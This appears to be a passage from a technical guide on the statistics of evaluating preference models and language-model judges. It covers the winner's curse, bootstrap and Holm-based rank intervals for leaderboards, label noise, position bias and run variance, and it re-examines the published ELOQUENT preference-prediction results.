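The winner's curse affects developers who choose between versions of their own model, too. Andresen and colleagues trained their ELOQUENT classifier with four combinations of two settings: weight decay, which discourages large parameter values, and a cap on the size of the gradients used in training. They scored each version on the 99 labeled comparisons in the development split. All four got 51 naturalness labels and 95 safety labels right. The other results differed:

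| Weight decay | Gradient cap | Relevance | Truthfulness | Overall quality | Total for five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 58 | 83 | 57 | 344 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 60 | 81 | 52 | 339 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 51 | 82 | 48 | 327 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 59 | 81 | 52 | 338 |

Their main results match the first row, which has the highest total, except that they list 82 truthfulness hits instead of 83, so one of the two tables presumably has an error.

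The same 99 comparisons were used both to pick the version and to report its accuracy. If the four versions are equally good, the gap between the best score and the average score estimates the gain from selection. For the total, this gap is 7 hits out of 495, or 1.4 percentage points. On overall quality, the chosen version scores 4.8 points above the average of the four. The other three versions all score below the majority-label baseline on that criterion, so the chosen version's one-hit lead over the baseline may be due to selection.

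The search covered more than four settings. Andresen and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, which doesn't have the same criteria as ELOQUENT, so they also tried different substitutes, such as using honesty scores for safety, and kept those that worked well. They don't say how many combinations they tried, so nobody can calculate the full effect of selection.

The test split provided a clean check because the organizers withheld its labels. Truthfulness accuracy fell only slightly, to 81.4%, but overall quality accuracy fell from 57.6% to 24.7%. Selection among a few versions can't explain a drop that large. A different mix of "A" and "B" labels probably contributed, as it did for naturalness.

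Andresen and colleagues write that the 99 comparisons seemed too few to split into tuning and test sets. They could instead have tuned on UltraFeedback, which has almost 64,000 instructions, and then tested once on all 99 comparisons. A larger benchmark can be split with little loss of precision. *Beyond Rubrics* uses 100 prompts from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to develop its judge's instructions and tests on the rest. This leaves 350 of the 450 safety prompts for testing, which makes the standard error only 13% larger.

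### A bootstrap for the whole leaderboard

Nobody can split a public leaderboard after the fact, so Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse by resampling. Their input is a table with one row per task and one column per model. They draw whole rows, as in the paired bootstrap, which preserves the correlation between models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw m of the N tasks with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
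2. Score and rank all the models on this resample.
3. For each position in the ranking, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat 5,000 times, average the differences for each position, and multiply by sqrt(m/N).

The result is the *score adjustment*, the amount to subtract from the score at that position. It applies to whichever model is in that position.

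This *m-out-of-N bootstrap* differs from the ordinary one by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Two equally good models almost always have slightly different scores by chance. An ordinary bootstrap treats that gap as real, so the model that happened to score higher comes out ahead in too many resamples. Smaller resamples are noisier, so the gap matters less and the order of equally good models changes more often. The factor sqrt(m/N) then scales the effect back to the noise level of the full benchmark.

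The same resamples show how uncertain the order is. A model's *rank probability* for a position is the share of resamples in which it takes that position. Its 80% *rank interval* runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its positions across resamples. Xu and colleagues form *tiers* by going down the leaderboard and adding models to a tier as long as the rank intervals of all its models share at least one position. Requiring a shared position prevents a chain of overlapping intervals from putting models that are far apart in the same tier.

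The main example is a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, in which 173 AI systems tried to fix 500 software issues. Two systems tied for first with 79.2%. An adjustment of 0.9 points lowers both scores to 78.3%. The two systems came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place system in 26.4%. Both leaders have a rank interval of 1 to 6, and 13 systems share the leading tier. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

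Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It exceeds 1 point on seven of them, and on 12 the leading tier contains more than one model. The results for LiveBench, a test with several categories of questions, show what happens when an evaluator splits a score. All four rows cover the same 81 models:

| LiveBench score | Tasks | Adjustment for first place | Models in leading tier |
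|---|---|---|---|
| All three categories | 318 | 0.12 points | 1 |
| Coding | 128 | 1.11 points | 2 |
| Language | 140 | 1.90 points | 4 |
| Instruction following | 50 | 3.86 points | 19 |

The combined score has a clear winner, but none of the categories does. A leaderboard of reward models could likewise have a clear leader on average accuracy but not on safety.

#### How well the adjustment works

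Xu and colleagues checked the method by randomly splitting each benchmark in half 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustments on one half, then scored the same models on the other half, where luck in the first half no longer helped. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the size of the mean error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73 for first place and by about half for positions two to five. These errors are larger than on the full benchmarks because halving the number of tasks makes the overstatement about 1.4 times as large.

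Some failures don't show in the average. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the adjustment left 3.2 points of a 7.8-point error. On two benchmarks with a clear leader, it was too large and increased the error, from 0.2 to 0.4 points on one and from 0.2 to 0.6 on the other. The method can't precisely identify when a leader is far enough ahead to need no adjustment.

In a simulation of 100 leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified, with known true accuracies, the winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high before the adjustment and 0.21 points too high after it. An ordinary bootstrap left an overstatement of 0.46 points, and a form of partial pooling left 1.10. But the typical error of a winner's score (root mean squared error) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the adjustment does not remove ordinary sampling error.

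#### Assumptions

The mathematical guarantee holds as the number of tasks grows, provided the set of models is fixed and the tasks are independent. It also assumes that models fall into groups, with exactly equal accuracy within each group and clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues describe this assumption as an idealization of models that are too close to separate.

The resample size m has to be chosen by judgment, and the choice affects the adjustment. For first place alone on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment is 1.1 points with m = N^0.9 and 1.9 points with m = N^0.4. (The 0.9 points quoted above is the average for the two tied positions.) The leading tier also grows with the level of the rank intervals, from 13 systems at 80% to 24 at 95%.

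The 500 issues come from only 12 software projects, so they may not be independent. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the adjustment barely changed, but the leading tier shrank from 13 systems to 4. The clustered version uses the noise level of all 500 tasks, while the main version uses resamples of 268, which are about 37% noisier. The main version's rank intervals would be wider for this reason alone, so the smaller tier doesn't show that clustering makes the ranking more certain. For a benchmark like ELOQUENT, the resampling unit would again have to be the prompt.

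### Rank intervals with guaranteed coverage

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build rank intervals from paired tests instead. Translated to a single criterion, and counting the best model as rank 1, their method works as follows:

1. Test the model against each of the others in both directions.
2. Apply Holm's procedure at the 2.5% level to the tests of whether another model is better, and separately to the tests of whether another model is worse.
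3. The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

If one of ten models is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than five, its rank interval is 3 to 5. The interval contains the model's true rank with at least 95% probability. If several models are tied, their true rank is the whole range of positions they share, and the interval has to contain all of it.

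This requirement is hard to meet. In their simulations, ordinary bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with ties. Intervals based on Holm's procedure contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases, but they were wider than necessary.

The 80% intervals of Xu and colleagues describe where a model tends to rank and aren't designed for this kind of coverage. If ten models are exactly tied, every position from 1 to 10 is a true rank for each of them, and an interval covering the middle 80% of a model's positions will usually leave some out. The Holm-based intervals are better for supporting a claim about a model's true rank, but they guarantee coverage only for a model chosen in advance, so they don't fully support a claim about whichever model comes first.

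Neuhof and Benjamini applied their method to 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In high school macroeconomics, the models fall into several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, all 15 are statistically indistinguishable, although the average over subjects puts them in a definite order.

Their framework is hierarchical because a second level predicts a model's rank on a new subject. The predicted range runs from a low percentile of the lower ends of the model's rank intervals across all the subjects to a high percentile of the upper ends. The prediction is valid if the new subject comes from the same population as the old ones.

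This second level is of little use for preference criteria. With only five criteria, the highest nontrivial confidence level it can provide is about 62%. Safety and truthfulness are also not random draws from a population of criteria, so good ranks on relevance and naturalness are weak evidence of a model's rank on safety. The separate intervals for each criterion are more useful.

A simpler kind of tier consists of all the models whose confidence intervals overlap the leader's. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, use it in a German benchmark for public administration, with 39 language models and 95% bootstrap intervals:

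| Task | Models in top tier | Neighboring pairs with separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 1 | 7 of 38 |
| Question answering | 16 | 2 of 38 |
| Topic extraction | 7 | 1 of 38 |
| Average of the three | 10 | 6 of 38 |

Requiring that intervals not overlap is stricter than a paired test, so a paired test might show that some of the 16 models in the question-answering tier are clearly worse than the leader. The strictness also partly makes up for not correcting for multiple comparisons. If two models have independent estimates with equal standard errors, non-overlapping intervals imply a p-value below about 0.006, which is roughly what Bonferroni would require for nine tests.

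Dalerci and colleagues sensibly recommend reading the question-answering and topic-extraction results as tiers. They write that summarization rankings are meaningful "down to individual positions". That holds for first place, but 31 of the 38 neighboring pairs have overlapping intervals, so they don't establish most of the order below it.

### Safety and factuality on RewardBench 2

Applying this treatment to recent RewardBench 2 scores shows which orderings still hold. *VERA* (2026), a paper on adapting language-model judges, lists 91.3% on safety and 87.2% on factuality for LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that evaluates responses. These scores correspond to 411 of 450 and 414 of 475 prompts. *VERA* also gives safety scores for two judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Two more entries come from Lail and Markham's GPT-5.4 judge, one for its original form and one for the version with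 the added sentence and eight ratings.

The rank intervals below use the method of Neuhof and Benjamini, with p-values calculated from the published totals as if the evaluators' errors were independent.

| Evaluator | Safety | Rank interval | Factuality | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, improved | 93.2% | 1 to 2 | 89.1% | 1 to 2 |
| LMUnit 72B | 91.3% | 1 to 3 | 87.2% | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-5.4, original | 87.3% | 2 to 3 | 76.4% | 3 |
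| Qwen3 8B judge | 81.4% | 4 to 5 | – | – |
| Qwen3 14B judge | 81.1% | 4 to 5 | – | – |

The top two judges can't be ranked against each other on either criterion. They differ by 1.9 points on safety, and even a paired test would find that significant only if exactly one of them was right on fewer than about 4% of items, which is unlikely at these accuracies. Both Qwen3 judges score below the other three on safety, but the data don't show which of the two is better.

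LMUnit's lead over the original GPT-5.4 judge is clear on factuality (10.8 points) but not on safety (4.0 points). A paired test would probably confirm the safety lead, because the lead would remain significant after Holm's correction if exactly one of the two models was correct on fewer than about 14% of the items.

Statistical significance doesn't make the comparison fair, though. The original GPT-5.4 judge would score higher under a more lenient rule for ties than Lail and Markham's, and LMUnit's lead on factuality might then shrink considerably. The Qwen3 scores come from a different procedure, in which the judge picks one of four responses and the score is averaged over four orderings.

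Comparisons within one paper avoid this problem, and *VERA* reports a gap too large for any correction to remove. Adapting the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with the paper's method lowered its safety accuracy from 81.4% to 50.4%, a drop of about ten standard errors even if we treat the two results as independent. The larger judge's safety accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. The training data had no specific safety objective, which may explain these drops. The method improved scores in all five other domains, so whether the original or adapted judge ranks higher depends on the criterion.

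Anyone can now do this analysis properly for a much larger group, because a Stanford page for the benchmark by Malik and colleagues provides the individual results of 188 systems on 1,824 items. To compare one system with the other 187, Holm's procedure first requires a gap of about 5.4 points on the safety prompts if the discordant share is 10%. Once the procedure has separated the leader from all but the 20 closest systems, the required gap falls to about 4.5 points. If the 20 best systems were equally good, the top safety score would overstate true accuracy by about 2 points.

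## Sources of error that the interval leaves out

A confidence interval estimates how much the score would vary with other comparisons, treating the recorded labels and predictions as fixed. But another annotator might have chosen different labels, and a second run of a language-model judge might have produced different answers. If such variation is independent from one comparison to the next, the width of the interval already reflects it, because it adds to the scatter of hits and misses. The interval does not correct for wrong labels, which can shift the score itself. It also leaves out the effect of anything that influences many comparisons at once, such as the wording of the judge's instructions, because the results of a single run cannot show that effect.

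### Random errors in the labels

Suppose one response in each comparison really is better, and the annotator picks the wrong one with probability e, regardless of what the preference model predicts. A model with true accuracy a can score a hit in two ways. Either the model and the annotator are both right, which has probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. Adding the two gives

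observed accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e).

At e = 15%, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 78%, and a perfect model scores 85%. When we subtract one model's score from another's, the constant term e cancels and the true gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a true gap of 2 points becomes 1.4 points.

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. With two labels, exactly one model is right whenever the models' predictions differ, so label errors make the split of discordant comparisons between the two models more even without changing their number. If 10% of comparisons are discordant, detecting a true gap of 2 points with 80% power takes about 4,000 comparisons at e = 15%, instead of 1,960 with perfect labels.

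With ELOQUENT's four labels, a wrong prediction matches a wrong label less often. If both kinds of error are spread evenly over the remaining labels, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 4e/3, which is 0.8 at e = 15%. Rare labels are a bigger concern. If annotators flag one response as more harmful in 1% of the pairs where both are fine, 99 safety comparisons will contain about one false decisive label, and the development split has only three decisive safety labels in total.

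### Checking the labels with a second annotator

A second set of labels makes it possible to estimate e. Two annotators who make independent errors disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is D = 2e(1 − e). Rearranging gives

1 − 2e = sqrt(1 − 2D).

If the two labels differ on 25.5% of two-way comparisons, the label error rate e is 15%. With 200 comparisons labeled twice, the 95% interval for e would run from about 11% to 20%, which is narrow enough to show whether label noise is a serious problem.

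Nobody can do this with the published ELOQUENT labels, because only one person seems to have judged most pairs. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, is better suited. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has labels from two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each annotator gave an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

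Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two expert annotators chose different labels on 50.1% of pairs. A tie is a separate label, so some of these disagreements are between a narrow win and a tie. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed among themselves, the two groups chose different labels 23.6% of the time and opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

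Disagreement on the individual criteria is also large. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted a MultiPref annotator's overall choice by picking the response that was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This rule picked the wrong response 0.6% of the time with the annotator's own criterion scores, and 28.8% of the time with the average scores of the other annotators on the same 2,707 comparisons. Using a single other annotator's scores gave a similar increase, so averaging wasn't the cause. These figures combine the criteria, so measuring disagreement about safety would require comparing the annotators' harmlessness labels directly.

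Raw agreement is a poor way to compare criteria because chance agreement depends on how common each label is. If two annotators chose labels at random with the frequencies in the ELOQUENT development split, they would agree 41% of the time on overall quality, 74% on truthfulness and 94% on safety. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a language model should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, the two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time on one question. This was slightly less than the 97.77% expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa was −0.010. On another question, agreement was similar, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985.

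If two labels are equally common and annotators err independently at the same rate e, the kappa between two annotators is (1 − 2e)². Measuring accuracy against one annotator's labels multiplies a true gap by 1 − 2e, which is the square root of kappa. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each response. Both figures are for overall judgments and use a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, so the conversion is rough. It suggests that with one annotator per comparison, a true gap of 2 points would shrink to about 1.0 point on MultiPref and 1.2 points on HelpSteer2.

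Agreement can also look higher than it was if a dataset's builders remove disagreements before publishing. For each pair, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the three annotations that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. This may produce cleaner labels, but the remaining agreement is weak evidence of how people judge unfiltered pairs.

#### One label per comparison or several?

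Taking the majority vote of three annotators reduces an error rate of 15% to about 6%, but it requires three times as many labels. An evaluator with a fixed budget usually learns more from new comparisons. With 1,200 labels and a discordant share of 10%, the smallest true gap an evaluator can detect is about 3.7 points if 1,200 comparisons are labeled once, and about 5.0 points if 400 are labeled three times. These figures assume independent comparisons and random errors. ELOQUENT's use of one annotator per pair was therefore a reasonable use of the budget, but a second label on a random subset would have shown how noisy the labels are.

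Annotators can disagree without either being wrong, particularly about overall quality. If 70% of people prefer response A, even a perfect judge of majority opinion will match a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a series of public tasks on learning from such disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the share of annotators who preferred each response rather than a single winner. Treating one of two conflicting labels as wrong is more natural for truthfulness, since annotators can check the facts.

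### Errors that annotators and models share

The formula for random errors fails if annotators and a preference model make the same mistakes. An annotator and a judge might both trust a fluent but false explanation, for example. Let j be the share of comparisons on which both are wrong. With two labels, they then agree on the wrong response, and the model scores a hit. In general,

observed accuracy = a − e + 2j.

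If the errors are unrelated, j is e(1 − a) and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The observed ranking can be wrong if they are related. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. Model 1 has a true accuracy of 92%, and its errors are unrelated to the annotators', so it scores 83.6%. Model 2 has a true accuracy of 90%, but half of its errors are on comparisons the annotators also got wrong, so it scores 90%. The worse model leads by 6.4 points, and a larger test would make that lead look more certain.

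A second annotator with the same weakness wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two would agree. The evaluator needs more reliable labels for a random sample of comparisons, perhaps from experts with time to check sources. The sample has to include comparisons where the model agreed with the original label, because rechecking only the disagreements can correct labeling errors that lowered the model's measured accuracy but would miss any that raised it.

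Jha's results show that a judge's score depends on who supplied the labels. Three judges saw 2,500 MultiPref pairs in both orders, and the table covers the pairs on which each judge's answer was consistent:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) |
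| Gemma 4 26B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) |

The differences fall to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when all pairs count. Jha suggests that the judges' developers may have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but could not test this. The experts may also have been wrong in some cases where the groups disagreed. Still, the differences are as large as many published gaps between judges, and an interval calculated over comparisons labeled by one group doesn't include them.

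### Two runs of the same baseline

Two teams in the ELOQUENT task published results for the organizers' Llama 3.1 baseline. Andresen and colleagues ran it on the 99 comparisons in the development split. Gunti and Rorissa (2025) appear to have used the same comparisons in *Evaluating the Performance of the Finetuned Quantized Llama 3*. Their table's caption mentions the test split, but the text refers to the validation labels, and all five percentages correspond to whole numbers of hits out of 99, but not out of the 1,248 comparisons in the test split.

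| Criterion | Hits, Andresen and colleagues | Hits, Gunti and Rorissa |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 26 | 23 |
| Naturalness | 35 | 29 |
| Truthfulness | 9 | 11 |
| Safety | 8 | 13 |
| Overall quality | 52 | 42 |

The scores for overall quality differ by 10 points, although the model, the comparisons and the labels were supposedly the same. Neither paper explains the gap. There are several candidates:

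- **Sampling temperature.** This setting controls how much randomness there is in a language model's choice of words. Gunti and Rorissa don't give the sampling settings for the baseline.
- **Prompt and code.** Andresen and colleagues adapted the organizers' script, and even a small change in the instructions can affect a judge's answers.
- **Quantization.** Storing a model's numbers with less precision can change some of its answers. Gunti and Rorissa loaded their own fine-tuned model in 4-bit form and don't say whether they did the same with the baseline.
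- **Parsing.** A program has to convert the judge's text into one of four labels. Two programs can treat an unclear answer differently.

Even the model that produced the baseline's test scores is uncertain. Mikhailov and colleagues say it was Llama 3.1 8B, while Butenko attributes the same scores to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

Random sampling could just about explain the gap. Wang found that, on many tests with right and wrong answers, a simple statistical model predicts how much language models' answers vary. Applied here, that model gives the difference in hits between two runs a variance of about n × p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For overall quality, the standard deviation is 5 hits, so two runs would differ by 10 or more about one time in 20. For safety, the difference of 5 hits is about 1.6 standard deviations. If either team used a temperature near zero, sampling would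 explain less.

The two runs' safety scores may differ for a more systematic reason. Only three of the safety labels are decisive, so at least 10 of the 13 hits in Gunti and Rorissa's run were correct "both good" answers. Andresen and colleagues' run had at most 8 such answers. A different prompt or parser could make a judge call more ties, but chance could also produce this pattern.

Jha's experiments suggest that output format is a likelier source of error than small changes in numerical precision. When one judge answered with a bare label instead of a structured data format, with the same prompt, temperature and seed, only 47.2% of its answers on 500 pairs stayed the same. The changes were systematic, with 146 answers moving from A to B and only 3 from B to A. Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit precision while keeping the structured format left at least 94.6% of answers unchanged. This result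 is weaker evidence about 4-bit models, which are a cruder approximation.

To find out, a team could rerun the baseline several times without changing anything, then change one setting at a time. The ELOQUENT Lab also publishes the organizers' baseline predictions for the development split as a sample submission, and either team could have compared its answers with them one by one.

The difference between the splits also affects Gunti and Rorissa's conclusions. They compare the baseline's score on 99 development comparisons with their fine-tuned model's score on the test split, which gives a relevance gain of 16.8 points. The gain falls to 6.2 points if the baseline's test-split score is used instead, which Mikhailov and colleagues list as 33.81%.

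### The order of the responses

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a language-model judge reads both responses together and may favor whichever comes first. In Jha's study, swapping the order reversed the three judges' preferences on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs.

The order of the responses matters most when a judge has little basis for a choice. Pan and colleagues gave six judges a list showing which response was better on each of five criteria, and told them to name a winner only if no criterion favored the other response. On 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, the judge GLM-4-9B still named a winner 1,091 times. It chose the same response in both orders on only 176 of the pairs.

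A judge's bias toward the first or second response can raise or lower its score if the preferred response appears in one position more often than the other. In the ELOQUENT development split, the more natural response comes first in 51 of the 72 decisive comparisons. A judge that always picked the first response would score 71% on them, and 29% if someone reversed the order of every pair.

Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results remedies position bias. A judge that reverses its preference on a decisive comparison when the order is swapped is right in exactly one order, so it scores 0.5 on that comparison. If it does this on 24% of decisive comparisons, its average accuracy on them can't exceed 88%. The two results come from the same comparison, so they don't double n in the standard error formula.

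### Training seeds

The *training seed* determines the random initial values and the random order of the examples used in training. Two reward models trained in the same way with different seeds will differ in accuracy, which matters for any claim that one training method is better than another.

A significance test on the comparisons can't rule out that a difference between two models comes from their training seeds. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would predict on one question-answering test, but fewer did on another. On the first test, a "significant improvement" could therefore come from the seed alone. Both tests measured correct answers, and seeds may matter more or less for reward models.

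An evaluator can estimate the effect by training several versions and calculating the spread of their scores, but a reliable estimate takes many versions. In *RewardExplainer*, the explainer's lead over GPT-4o had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the three training runs. With only three values, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is roughly 0.4 to 4.9 points. The 0.8-point figure also includes some randomness from the explanations.

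### Splitting the variance

If a judge answers each comparison several times, the evaluator can separate the variance due to the choice of comparisons from the variance between runs. Let K be the number of runs, and let pᵢ be the share of runs in which the judge gets comparison i right. Wang's estimates are

run variance = K/(K − 1) × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

comparison variance = variance of pᵢ − [average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(K − 1).

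The subtraction in the second formula is needed because luck makes the pᵢ differ even when all comparisons are equally hard. The two variances add up to p(1 − p), the variance in the ordinary formula. For an average over K runs on n independent comparisons,

standard error = sqrt((comparison variance + run variance/K)/n).

For example, suppose a judge answers 100 comparisons five times each. It is always right on 60, always wrong on 10, and right three times out of five on the other 30, for an accuracy of 78%. The run variance is 0.090 and the comparison variance is 0.082. The standard error is 4.1 points with one run and 3.2 points with five. Even with unlimited runs it would be 2.9 points, because the test would still contain only 100 comparisons.

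Averaging over runs helps more when measuring the difference between two judges on the same comparisons. Shared difficulty cancels out of that difference, which reduces the comparison variance but not the run variance. On a set of 500 math problems, Wang found that the standard error due to the choice of problems was usually less than half of that due to sampling answers. Averaging helps less at low temperatures. On a programming test, run variance made up more than half of the total variance at a temperature of 0.8 but less than half at 0.2.

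Averaged accuracy describes a judge that answers each comparison once. If a judge is right 60% of the time on every comparison, its averaged accuracy is 60%, but a majority vote over enough answers would be right almost every time. A developer who plans to use a majority vote should therefore measure the vote's accuracy directly.

#### Using the individual results

Individual answers give a much more precise estimate of run variance than the standard deviation of the runs' total scores, which discards most of the information. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual answers.

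In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) report two kinds of uncertainty for seven AI systems that attempted each of 100 programming tasks five times. The 95% margins are 3.3 to 5.5 points for the choice of tasks, but only 0.4 to 1.9 points for variation between runs. They rightly warn that a leaderboard showing only the variation between runs understates the uncertainty.

Their margins for variation between runs also show the weakness of using totals. Claude Fable 5.1 has the smallest margin, 0.4 points, although its scores on individual tasks vary the most between runs. Its average standard deviation within a task is 16.9 points, so the margin should be at least 1.96 × 16.9/√500, or about 1.5 points, and its five totals were probably close together by chance.

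#### Adding training seeds

For a claim about a training method, suppose S versions with different seeds each judge the same n comparisons K times. The variance of the average score is approximately

seed variance/S + comparison variance/n + run variance/(n × S × K).

(A fuller formula has a term for comparisons that only some versions find hard, which shrinks with n × S. If comparisons share prompts, n in the second term should be the effective sample size.)

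The variance from the training seed isn't divided by n, so adding comparisons doesn't reduce it. Suppose seeds change a reward model's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point. At 90% accuracy on 450 safety prompts, the standard error is 1.4 points for one trained version and 1.7 points once we include seed variance. With 4,500 prompts, these fall to 0.4 and 1.1 points. At that point, training another version with a different seed is more useful than writing more prompts.

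The same reasoning applies to the wording of a judge's instructions. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about a judge under any reasonable prompt needs to vary the prompt, because repeating the same one doesn't measure how much the results depend on its wording.

### Unrepresentative prompts

All of these sources can add variance, and repeating the relevant step shows how much. If a benchmark's prompts differ from the ones a preference model will face, however, its score is biased for that use, and a larger sample from the same source gives a narrower interval around the wrong value.

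ELOQUENT takes 25 instructions from each of five collections, so news material makes up about a fifth of the score. Suppose a judge's truthfulness accuracy is 85% on the chat prompts and 65% on the news material. Its benchmark score would be 81%, which is too low an estimate for a chat product and too high for a news summarizer. With 1,248 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the interval includes neither 85% nor 65%.

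An evaluator who knows the mix of prompts in actual use can calculate accuracy for each collection and weight the results to match that mix. This reduces precision because each collection contains less data. For example, the estimate for news comes from 250 comparisons on only 25 instructions.

Weighting can't correct for prompts that are missing from the benchmark. ELOQUENT's annotators skipped long and highly specialized tasks, where truthfulness is probably hardest to judge. If a share m of real prompts has no counterpart in the benchmark and accuracy on the rest is a, overall accuracy could be anywhere from (1 − m)a to (1 − m)a + m. For example, if a judge scores 80% on truthfulness and a tenth of real prompts have no counterpart, its accuracy in use could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, even if the benchmark score had no sampling error.

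Only data from the missing prompts can narrow that range. If a judge got 80 right out of a random sample of 100 carefully labeled prompts from the intended use, the interval would be about 71% to 87%. That is wide, but it estimates the accuracy the developer cares about.

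## A published results table re-examined, and what a report should state

The organizers of the preference prediction task at ELOQUENT, a lab hosted by the CLEF conference, published one accuracy per team and criterion, with no counts, label shares or intervals. Mikhailov and colleagues list three teams and the organizers' Llama baseline. VerbaNexAI, a Colombian team, came first, and UTK, the University of Tennessee team of Gunti and Rorissa, came second. FHS, the University of Oslo team of Andresen and colleagues, submitted after the deadline and has no official rank. These are still the task's latest results, because ELOQUENT's 2026 page lists three other tasks.

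### From percentages to hits

Andresen and colleagues' test scores fit 1,248 comparisons rather than the 1,242 in the organizers' overview, and the winning team gives a third figure, 1,247, in Almanza-Gonzalez, Serrano and colleagues (2025), *Prediction of Human Preferences and Explanation Generation with LLM*. All 20 published accuracies correspond to a whole number of hits out of 1,248. Only six of them fit 1,242, and only two fit 1,247. (VerbaNexAI's 94.15% on safety would not have settled the matter alone, since it could be 1,175 of 1,248 or 1,174 of 1,247.)

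The table shows the recovered hits. FHS has two columns because Andresen and colleagues' own paper gives different test scores from the overview.

| Criterion | VerbaNexAI | FHS, overview | FHS, own paper | UTK | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 573 | 638 | 639 | 499 | 422 |
| Naturalness | 378 | 554 | 388 | 412 | 364 |
| Truthfulness | 938 | 1,005 | 1,016 | 482 | 224 |
| Safety | 1,175 | 1,040 | 1,135 | 611 | 224 |
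| Overall quality | 492 | 126 | 308 | 412 | 619 |
| Average accuracy | 57.0% | 53.9% | 55.9% | 38.7% | 29.7% |

The two FHS columns can't come from the same predictions. Andresen and colleagues' classifier always answered "A" on naturalness and scored 388 hits, so the version with 554 hits must have given different answers. The overview also says that FHS trained partly on the development split, whereas Andresen and colleagues describe training only on UltraFeedback. The organizers may have scored a different version of the classifier, but neither paper mentions the discrepancy.

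The comparison counts are also inconsistent. Ten pairs for each of 125 instructions make 1,250 comparisons, but the development and test splits together contain 1,347, so at least 97 must be repeats or come from other instructions. If some development comparisons reappear in the test split, UTK trained on part of the test data, and VerbaNexAI could have retrieved the correct labels as examples for its prompts. Publishing the instruction for each comparison would show whether this happened.

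### Three gaps

The next table tests three gaps between scores in the overview. The z value is the gap divided by its standard error, with the two systems' errors treated as unrelated. The last column assumes a design effect of 2.8 to allow for comparisons that share a prompt.

| Gap | Size | z if comparisons are independent | z with a design effect of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, VerbaNexAI over FHS | 10.8 points | 8.7 | 5.2 |
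| Truthfulness, FHS over VerbaNexAI | 5.4 points | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Naturalness, UTK over VerbaNexAI | 2.7 points | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The safety gap is too large to be sampling noise. Four systems and five criteria allow 30 pairwise tests, so a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 3.1. The observed z of 5.2 is well above that. Even if the two systems never missed the same comparison and all ten results for a prompt always agreed, z would be about 2.5.

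But the size of the gap depends on which FHS score is right. With the 1,135 hits reported in Andresen and colleagues' own paper, the gap shrinks to 3.2 points, and z is 3.1 before adjusting for shared prompts and 1.8 after.

The truthfulness gap is harder to judge. With the assumed design effect, a paired test would find it significant if fewer than about 417 of the 1,248 comparisons were discordant. Two systems with unrelated errors would have about 432 discordant comparisons. Both systems seem to answer "both good" on most truthfulness comparisons, so their errors probably overlap, and a paired test might well confirm FHS's lead. With FHS's own score, the gap is 6.25 points and z is 2.3 even after the adjustment.

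The naturalness gap is within sampling error even before any adjustment. It could be significant in a paired test only if UTK and VerbaNexAI disagreed on fewer than about 300 comparisons, or about 107 with the design effect. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 540. Agreement close enough for significance is unlikely between a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model that works from retrieved examples.

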